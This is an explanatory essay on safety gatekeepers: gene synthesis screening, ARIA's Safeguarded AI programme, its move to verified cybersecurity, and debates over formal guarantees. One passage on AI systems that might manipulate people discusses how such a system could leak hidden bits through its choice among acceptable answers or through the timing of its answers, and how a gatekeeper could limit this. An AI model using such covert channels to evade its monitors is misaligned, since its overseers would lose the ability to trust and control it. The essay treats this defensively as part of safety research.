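Many biological experiments need DNA the laboratory does not have. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that researchers can design a sequence on a computer and order it like any other supply. The company that makes the DNA can act as a second gatekeeper, separate from the laboratory and the AI system that designed the sequence.

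Delivery usually takes a few days to several weeks, depending on the length and difficulty of the sequence. Software compares the order with known dangerous sequences, and the company checks who the customer is. Even if the software took an hour, that would be only 0.6% of a seven-day delivery time. A flagged order normally goes to a specialist, who may ask the customer about the intended use before approving or refusing the order. This review may add days, but most orders do not need it.

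Screening classifies orders by whether they resemble something dangerous, and it can miss dangerous orders or flag harmless ones. It does not prove that an order is safe. The DNA verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues imagined would need a model of what the sequence does in an organism and what people might do with it. Screening has no such model and does not bound the risk.

False alarms determine how much staff time the process needs. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a month and should refuse two of them. If screening catches both but also flags 1% of the others, specialists have to review about 102 orders a month, 100 of them legitimate. At an hour each, that takes about 102 hours. Specialists have enough time for each order if the company employs enough specialists.

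Much of the law is recent or still under discussion. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers in the United States were to buy from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced on 29 January 2026, would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations. Companies would have to screen both orders and customers, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's summary, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AIP's page tracking the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists no action after its introduction.

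The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the bill and says that many leading US firms already follow the standards it would set. A legal requirement would therefore matter most for the rest. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the gap is wider, because the country still lacks clear and accountable oversight of biological risks.

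The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree on it before it becomes law.

### When more time does not help

If a model leaves out how oxygen affects a mixture, searching for a proof for ten hours instead of ten seconds will not correct the omission. The search may end without a certificate or, worse, produce one that is valid for the model even though the mixture behaves differently in the real container. Laboratories can tolerate a long wait, but for biological effects the extra time does little to help a gatekeeper that only calculates.

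A laboratory can use the time to experiment instead. Ginkgo's robots tested thousands of mixtures at 20 µL each, and a similar trial before a larger run might take a day. Like a staged release, a small trial can reveal effects that nobody thought to model, but it may not show what happens in a larger container or after several months. The trial is also an action, so someone must first be confident that it is safe.

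A checker can sometimes provide that confidence without predicting the biology. Suppose an AI system designs a new piece of DNA for harmless laboratory bacteria, and nobody can prove what the altered bacteria will do. A checker can still confirm that the protocol opens their containers only inside a sealed cabinet, and that all waste goes through a steriliser at 121 °C for the required time before it leaves. These conditions concern the robot's movements and instrument settings, and a program could check them in seconds.

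Such a certificate is useful, but it depends on the cabinet being sealed, the steriliser working and people loading the right materials. It also covers only what happens inside the laboratory. Once the product is given to patients or released into the environment, it is no longer contained, and safety depends on the biological effect that the checker could not predict. Drug developers study such effects in trials that take years, and a faster proof checker would do little to shorten them.

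## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: from electricity grids to software

ARIA planned to demonstrate the first gatekeepers from its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in physical systems such as electricity grids. In 2026 it switched to cybersecurity. Cybersecurity suits slow proof searches because developers can certify software before anyone runs it, but ARIA gave other reasons for the change.

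### What the first demonstration was for

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out to answer three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI system trained to meet such a specification would be uncompetitive, and that nobody would use such a system. To answer the third objection, he wanted an organisation to run a gatekeeper-protected system in production. He hoped the programme would produce a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

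He also wanted to persuade rival AI developers and governments that they could afford to agree on gatekeepers. In his model, each of two rivals decides whether to use superhuman AI only with safety guarantees. A rival that accepts this limit gives up most of AI's value during a transition period and none of it afterwards. Dalrymple discounts future value at 5.33% a year, which gives:

share of value kept = γᵀ + (1 − γᵀ) × share kept during the transition

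Here T is the length of the transition in years, and γ is 1 ÷ 1.0533. Dalrymple argued that cooperation could become rational if the transition took less than 15 years and kept more than 5% of the value during that time. The table applies the formula to his figures.

| Case | Length of transition | Share kept during it | Share kept overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
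| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
| What would then be true | 10 years | 17% | 66% |

The length of the transition matters most. With a 30-year transition, keeping 17% of the value during the transition instead of 3% would raise the overall share only to 34%. With a 10-year transition, the overall share would be 61% even at 3%. A gatekeeper that delays actions reduces the share kept during the transition, so in this model slow checks lose less value than slow research. But the result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 1% a year, the 30-year transition in the first row would keep 75% of the value.

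### Seven criteria, none of them about speed

Dalrymple listed seven criteria for an early application:

1. The problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to so large that solving it would be a breakthrough.
2. Scientists understand the system and can measure it in enough detail.
3. Small differences at the start do not make the outcome unpredictable.
4. Unreliability is keeping AI out of a field that needs high trust.
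5. The data is free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
6. Automated control would bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.
7. People already have a predictor or controller to compare the new one with.

The second and third criteria exclude much of biology, for the reasons that made Ginkgo's mixtures hard to predict. But none of the criteria concerns how long an action can wait, and the first may make it harder for a gatekeeper to meet a deadline, because a larger problem usually takes longer to check while the deadline stays the same. For example, an operator has about five minutes for a dispatch whether the grid has 57 buses or 10,000.

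Elsewhere in the thesis, Dalrymple suggests that one option for the machine-learning work is a verifier fast enough to run in real time. But his example applications range from some of the fastest decisions in engineering to some of the slowest. The times below are typical values, not figures from the thesis.

| Example | Time available for a decision |
|---|---|
| Allocating radio channels in a 5G network | About a millisecond or less |
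| Real-time power dispatch | About five minutes |
| Routing deliveries to customers | Minutes to hours |
| Optimising a clinical trial | Weeks or months |
| Planning transmission lines or a research portfolio | Months or years |

The thesis lists both planners and base stations as candidates for the same gatekeeper workflow, but they need quite different proofs. A planner with a year to decide has about 30 billion times as long as a base station with a millisecond. The planner could wait for a proof about one particular plan, while the base station would need a rule for allocating channels that engineers had certified beforehand.

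### The applications ARIA funded

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first phase of applications and planned a second phase, worth £8.4 million, about a year later. Dalrymple had brought this funding call forward after advice that people with real applications should influence the tools early. The teams were to find out what users needed and draft models and specifications by hand while other groups built the software.

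Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, concerns the electric cars, heat pumps and batteries connected to the edges of Britain's grid. Millions of these devices would be too complex for a traditional central controller, so the team wants each device to learn to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. The team also planned to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform. The announcement gives no response times, but they probably vary a lot, since a battery that supports the grid's frequency must react within seconds, while a car that needs to be charged by morning can wait for hours.

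The number of devices also matters. If a million devices each made a decision every five minutes, a central gatekeeper would have to check about 3,300 decisions a second. It could instead give each device a range of permitted behaviour in advance, but the ranges would have to be safe in combination. A million cars that started charging at once could overload a grid even if each car stayed within its limit.

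Oxford's other project uses probabilistic models to verify AI systems that analyse and automate business processes. The company Net AI has a project to save energy in mobile networks, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that collects information about such grants.

ARIA has published more about SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA's summary gives no timing requirements or measured savings, so it shows progress in understanding the problem but not yet a working gatekeeper. A decision about next month's stock could probably wait a day for a certificate, but a decision about a lorry whose refrigerator has failed could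 not.

### Why ARIA changed course

The machine-learning strand ended first. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals for a single £18 million award to a non-profit organisation. The winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of the programme in 2027. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the award because he thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He also already thought that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants.

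Dalrymple wanted to extend the programme's toolkit beyond controlling physical systems to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for links that once ran on dedicated wires, which gives attackers a way in.

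He gave two reasons for choosing such applications. First, if AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical systems. Second, he wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems as those systems took on longer research projects.

ARIA then moved the applications strand to cybersecurity and cancelled the planned second phase for physical systems. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

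A further reason ARIA gave for this second change was that events had disproved an assumption behind the applications strand. The strand was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. A gatekeeper protects people from the AI system behind it, but not from an attacker who uses another system without one. If such systems are widely available, it makes sense to strengthen the likely targets of attacks.

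In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann confirmed that the £18 million would go to tooling. She also judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before. Dalrymple's model had depended on rivals agreeing, but a water company can install a verified firewall without anyone else's agreement. This is presumably why she now puts more weight on making society resilient.

ARIA did not base any of these decisions on latency tolerance. On a link that carries 10 gigabits a second in packets of 1,500 bytes, a firewall receives a new packet about every 1.2 microseconds. But developers can prove the firewall's program correct before installing it, and the proof covers every packet, so packets don't have to wait for certification. A gatekeeper for dispatch has five minutes, about 250 million times as long, but may need a new certificate for each decision.

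### Eight-week cycles for verified software

ARIA opened its £20 million cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It planned to fund three to six teams to build and verify software, and a separate team to attack it. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one to attack it, and one to review the results and choose a new target. The attackers can follow development throughout.

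Projects that run from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 have time for eight of these cycles. In the same period, a team testing a grid controller against winter demand would get feedback from one full winter.

ARIA bases its case for cybersecurity on what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out only by sending data to a system. Software and processors follow exact rules, so engineers can in principle prove that a system always behaves as specified, which would leave such an attacker nothing to exploit. The claim excludes misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers, attacks that trick employees, and leaks through physical effects such as power use. ARIA cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave more than half of that cost.

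The attackers are there because a specification may be incomplete and some assumptions may fail in real use. A week is a short time to find such gaps, and a failed attack will not prove there are none. Still, the attack tests the specification itself, which a proof checker cannot do.

Each team can budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. That is more than 100 times what it cost for Serbanuta and colleagues' agents to prove all the VeriContest theorems, though production software will be much harder. ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA kept the call open for further teams, with quarterly reviews. By early October 2026, the first projects had been running for about five weeks, less than one cycle.

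### Two ways back to physical systems

ARIA has not ruled out physical applications. Ammann wants to move towards energy, transport, medical devices and industrial processes as the tools improve, and her list of possible applications still includes power dispatch. She has left open whether ARIA will issue another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

She describes two forms a system could take. One is certified decision support, in which a planning tool makes a recommendation and supplies a guarantee that a program can check against a formal model. At a drug company, for example, the tool might propose how to divide next month's stock between warehouses and prove that no hospital would run out as long as demand stayed within a stated range. A manager would still decide whether to follow the advice. Such planning already takes hours or days, so the search for a proof need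 not delay it.

The other form acts automatically and combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, much like the black-box simplex architecture. Engineers certify the behaviour of the three together, so they can do much of the proof before deployment, but the monitor and the switch to the backup must still meet the physical deadline.

Certified advice is easier to introduce because a person can reject it, but this protection weakens as decisions become more frequent. A manager can question one stock plan a month, but an operator who receives a new dispatch every five minutes has to judge 96 in an eight-hour shift and will probably approve most of them without much thought. The advice is then close to automatic control and, like automatic control, needs a proper fallback.

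### Whether useful guarantees are possible

Before she became director, Ammann defended the approach against two critics. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer, attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted. The team offered him co-authorship, but he does not believe the paper's core claims. Andrew Dickson wrote a long essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety.

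Both doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the systems that matter most. Ammann answers that the model only has to be conservative. For instance, it can give a correct upper limit of 50 degrees instead of predicting an exact temperature. It can also leave a quantity open where nobody knows the probabilities. She adds that, unlike an exact prediction, such a model doesn't require complete measurements of the starting conditions.

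Hatfield-Dodds replies that conservative models will turn out to be useless. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −100 °C and 100 °C will be correct, but it is too wide to help anyone decide what to wear. Giraud and colleagues had this problem on their largest grid, where the guaranteed limit on voltage violations was too loose to be useful. Electricity grids follow well-known equations, so the difficulty came from the neural network and the method of proof. Mehmood and colleagues' conservative check, however, was precise enough to let small groups of robots with simple equations of motion reach their targets.

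Ammann's own example is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on its error. A safety guarantee has to cover even the few bad shots that a player can make and still win the match.

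Dickson argues that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body at the level of molecules. Ammann proposes asking only whether the virus could enter a human cell. A program would test every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it could not infect anyone. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 relevant human ones, the program would have to test 30,000 pairs. At an hour each, this would take 30 hours on 1,000 processors, which a customer could easily wait for.

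The obstacle is accuracy rather than time. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond present capabilities and that the test would reject some useful gene therapies. The test would not cover toxins or bacteria, because they can harm people without entering cells as a virus does. Her proposal shows how a conservative model can make a problem smaller, but it does not show that anyone can yet build such a model for biology.

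### Specifications and missing demonstrations

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that supporters use closed, well-understood domains to show the approach is feasible, but justify its importance by the need for guarantees about advanced AI in general. He adds that the two arguments often come from different people. Another critic, who had worked on program synthesis, asked how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology.

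Ammann largely concedes that the approach is limited in scope. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She wants specifications that only rule out certain dangerous states in a given setting, without trying to describe everything people value. She thinks many such narrow applications could together cover a good part of the economy. This is a reasonable answer for grids and supply chains, but it leaves out much of what people now use AI for.

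For AI systems that might manipulate people, she proposes limiting what they can communicate. If a system must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or refuse, so each question lets it send at most one bit of hidden information. A system that answered every five minutes could send 288 bits, or 36 bytes, a day. If 1,024 different answers were acceptable, its choice among them could carry 10 bits each time.

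Proving that an answer is unique is an extra task that would lengthen the search. The timing of an answer could also carry a message. A gatekeeper could prevent this by releasing answers only at fixed times, but every answer would then wait as long as the slowest one the gatekeeper allows for.

Ammann's guarantees hold only if the world model is right, and the runtime monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection applies to an absolute guarantee, which Ammann does not claim.

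Hatfield-Dodds's demand for a demonstration is harder to answer. He calls the approach "vaporware" and says he would gladly see a project that might make him lose a bet. Ammann can point to verified software that withstood attacks on a crewed helicopter in a US defence programme, and to formal methods in aviation and railways, but none of these successes demonstrates a gatekeeper for an advanced AI system. ARIA also gave up the programme's most direct route to such a demonstration when it cancelled the second phase of physical applications. Recent AI proofs about software support Ammann's expectation that AI would make verification much cheaper, but they do not show whether the models of physical systems will be good enough.

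### Renewing a guarantee before it runs out

Ammann agrees that how far ahead anyone can guarantee safety is an open question. She argues that even short guarantees would be useful, because the operator can renew them. Shorter guarantees are easier to prove but need more frequent renewal, so the right length depends on the application.

An invented example shows why neither extreme is best. Suppose proving that a controller is safe for one hour takes 6 minutes, and each further hour doubles that time because the number of possible situations grows. Each renewal also takes 30 minutes to collect measurements and check assumptions.

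| Length of guarantee | Proof search | Total work per renewal | Work as share of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 minutes | 36 minutes | 60% |
| 3 hours | 24 minutes | 54 minutes | 30% |
| 5 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.1 hours | 42% |
| 7 hours | 6.4 hours | 6.9 hours | 99% |
| 8 hours | 12.8 hours | 13.3 hours | 166% |

A three-hour guarantee needs the least work. The fixed 30 minutes recurs too often with one-hour guarantees. A seven-hour guarantee leaves the operator only six minutes to spare, and an eight-hour guarantee expires before the next is ready. A second set of computers could start the next search earlier, but it would have to use an older forecast of the system's state.

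Frequent renewal also creates more chances to miss a deadline. If 1 renewal in 100 is late, a system with one-hour guarantees will need its fallback about every four days, and one with three-hour guarantees about every 12 or 13 days. Without a safe fallback, the operator may prefer a longer guarantee even if it takes more work.

A series of short guarantees can also leave a system in a state it cannot recover from. A reservoir controller might safely keep the gates closed for an hour, then do the same each hour until the water is so high that no gate setting can cope with the coming storm. The dam is then unsafe even though every certificate was correct. Each certificate must therefore also show that the system can still recover when the hour is over, which is why Ammann speaks of verifying that a policy is "safe or recoverable".

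The system's ability to recover may depend on events long after the certificate ends. If a drug factory needs three months to produce a new batch, cutting production today may cause a later shortage, and by next week it may be too late to prevent it. A certificate that covers only the next seven days' deliveries would not account for that shortage. The operator can renew the certificate every week, but each one has to cover at least the next three months.
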